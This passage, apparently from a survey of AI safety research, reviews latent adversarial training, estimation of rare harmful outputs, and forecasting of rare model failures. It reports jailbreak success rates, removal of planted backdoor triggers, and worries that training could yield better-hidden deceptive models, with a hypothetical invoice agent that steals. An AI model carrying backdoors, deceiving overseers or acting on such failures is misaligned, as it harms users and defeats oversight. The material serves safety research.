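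They did try to keep the perturbed activations realistic by clipping them to the range found in the current batch of examples. In the invoice example, if no activation in the batch exceeded 1, clipping would prevent the false alarm but also hide the real failure.

The adversary in these experiments pushed the target away from the right answer in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the adversary instead pushed the target towards a particular bad response $\tilde y_i$ by choosing the perturbation $\delta_i$ that minimises $L(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i), \tilde y_i)$. It perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

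| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With latent and word-code attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, which revises its prompts | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Strings found by gradient search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a general exam | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
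| Benign requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Because Sheshadri and colleagues added both kinds of attack at once, the Llama 3 results don't show how much the latent perturbations contributed. On Llama 2, their method matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training with text attacks on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes through the network. The researchers still found ways to break the Llama 3 model by hand. The benign requests it answered were also less demanding than some other benign requests, since the latent-trained model that Liu and colleagues tested refused almost every benign question in one set.

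Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to remove planted triggers without knowing the triggers, and suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The developer still needs at least a vague description of the hidden bad response, because the adversary has to push the target towards it. It is reasonable to expect a developer to have one if the concern is that an outsider might have trained the model to write insecure code, but the developer may not have one for a motive that arose by accident.

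*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses this dependence on chosen responses. It argues that existing latent training covers too narrow a range of behaviour, because real attacks make models misbehave in many ways. Its method learns several different perturbations without being given any bad responses to aim for. The method improved resistance to attacks while keeping over-refusal low. Other work, like that of Iwahana and colleagues, uses known triggers to help remove unknown ones. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) left unknown triggers working only 3% to 6% of the time in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

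### Estimating the chance of an unseen failure

ARC's plan to train against an estimated rate of catastrophe requires a way to estimate rates too low to measure by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), also from ARC, tested methods for this on a small scale. Each method had to estimate how often a language model with one, two or four layers would pick a given token as the most likely next one when fed random sequences of tokens. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

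One group of methods applies importance sampling to inputs, so it has to find some that produce the rare token. The other group, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find any such input. The main method of this kind records the model's final activations on ordinary samples and splits each set into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the token:

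$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ produces the token}\big\}$$

Suppose the token appears only when both parts of a sample are unusual, and each part is unusual once in 10,000 samples. If the parts are independent, the true probability is one in 100 million, so 65,000 samples will almost certainly not include a case. But they will include about six or seven unusual examples of each part. Pairing every example of one part with every example of the other gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, of which about 43 have both parts unusual, and this matches the true probability.

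The parts aren't really independent, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. On the four-layer model, the best sampling method was typically off by a factor of about 5 and activation extrapolation by about 9, compared with 14 for the best single guess applied to every token. (These factors are derived from the mean squared errors of the logarithms.) All the methods look more accurate here than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a correction fitted to known probabilities, and a developer wouldn't have those probabilities.

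Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it could help in training. Training a model to lower an estimate from importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since both rely on finding bad inputs. An estimate from activations could work when the search for inputs fails. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 fingerprint of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen fingerprint, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that fingerprint, about $2^{-256}$.

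Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same test without the correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input and so estimated a probability of zero, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method also works on activations but approaches the rare event in stages. It estimates how often the model gets part of the way to the token, then how often it gets further from there, and multiplies the results. For example, nine stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion.

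Their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better, because it erred by overestimating. A developer worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer the less accurate estimate. All these results come from tiny models and single tokens, whereas sabotage by an agent would take a long series of actions.

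### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, but with a more limited aim. They wanted to predict from a few hundred queries how bad the worst of tens of thousands would be. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the bad behaviour. This can be well above zero even when a single test response looks fine.

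Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx K n^{-s}$$

where $K$ and $s$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then used the formula for larger $n$. For illustration, suppose $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ for $n = 100$ and $10^{-4}$ for $n = 1{,}000$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. The small test would look safe, yet somewhere in the large deployment there would probably be a query that works one time in ten.

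Their main experiments sent 2024 Claude models generated requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Another test used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar choices, with varying system prompts. There, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

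To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* instead estimates the probability of a harmful reply in any wording. It uses importance sampling, drawing replies from a copy of the target whose activations have been shifted to make it less safe, and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The study also shows that one reply per request is weak evidence of safety. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. A plain paraphrase of one hateful request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

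Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and did not study what happens otherwise. Their method can therefore help when deployment differs from testing only in the number of queries. If the invoice-paying agent misbehaves only after a certain date, elicitation probabilities measured before that date contain no trend to extrapolate.

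### How much freedom to give the search

All these methods have a setting that controls how far the search may depart from inputs the developer already has. In relaxed adversarial training, it is the range of permitted descriptions and their estimated probabilities. In latent training, it is the size and location of the perturbation, and in the estimates it is the assumed distribution of inputs or activations. A search with too little freedom misses real failures, while one with too much finds failures that could never occur. Jones and colleagues similarly criticise methods that optimise for failures, because they can find cases too rare to matter and miss other failures by searching in the wrong place.

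False alarms may make the target worse at its job, because training it to behave well in impossible internal states could use up capacity. The drop in Llama 3's exam score may be a mild example. Jermyn suggested starting with tight limits on the adversary and loosening them as the target becomes more robust. Developers would notice if a limit was far too loose, because the adversary would win every time, but they would have no such warning if it was slightly too tight.

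Hubinger's formula includes a factor for how likely the situation is to arise, which latent training lacks. In principle, developers could weight each perturbation by the probability that a real input would produce the same activations. But that probability is hard to estimate for activations far outside the recorded range. Suppose one in a thousand of the developer's inputs pushes the invoice agent's activation above 1. If the activation's values follow a bell curve centred on zero, fewer than one input in $10^{50}$ will push it above 5, and the developer can ignore the failure. If the chance of exceeding a level instead falls with the cube of that level, one input in 125,000 will push it above 5, and a busy agent might steal every week.

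Parulekar and Liu had to choose a distribution for their estimator. Distributions with heavier tails than a bell curve worked considerably better, but their method still badly underestimated some probabilities, which they traced to a poor fit in the tails. Even a good fit to ordinary inputs might not help with RSA-2048, since an activation that responds only to its factors could stay near zero on every input until someone publishes those factors.

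Wu and Hilton mention a way to avoid guessing the deployment distribution. Developers could use a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input that might occur in deployment, then estimate whether the target would ever cause a catastrophe on it. But such a distribution would also contain many nonsense inputs, on which a harmless model might do something bad by accident. Catastrophe would therefore have to be defined so narrowly that only a model acting on purpose could cause one.

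### When training hides the failure

Training a target to lower any of these scores may change the score without removing the fault. One reader worried that Hubinger's penalty might lead to better-hidden deception. Readers of Jermyn's proposal raised a similar objection, that training might favour internals that are in effect encrypted, so the adversary can't find the dangerous switch. Jermyn agreed that training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that this would usually mean the target really is robust.

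Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. The danger at that stage is that training fits the overseer's particular mistakes, which he regards as ordinary overfitting and thinks is solvable. He would also use the overseer to enforce a property that is easier to verify than good behaviour in general, such as *myopia*, meaning that the model cares only about its immediate task. A myopic model has no reason to behave well now in order to gain something later.

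Jermyn also wrote that latent training has to begin early, because it can't make a model safe once the model is robustly deceptive. The experiments by Casper and Sheshadri and their colleagues did not test this, since they applied latent training to finished models, including some in which they had already planted the triggers.
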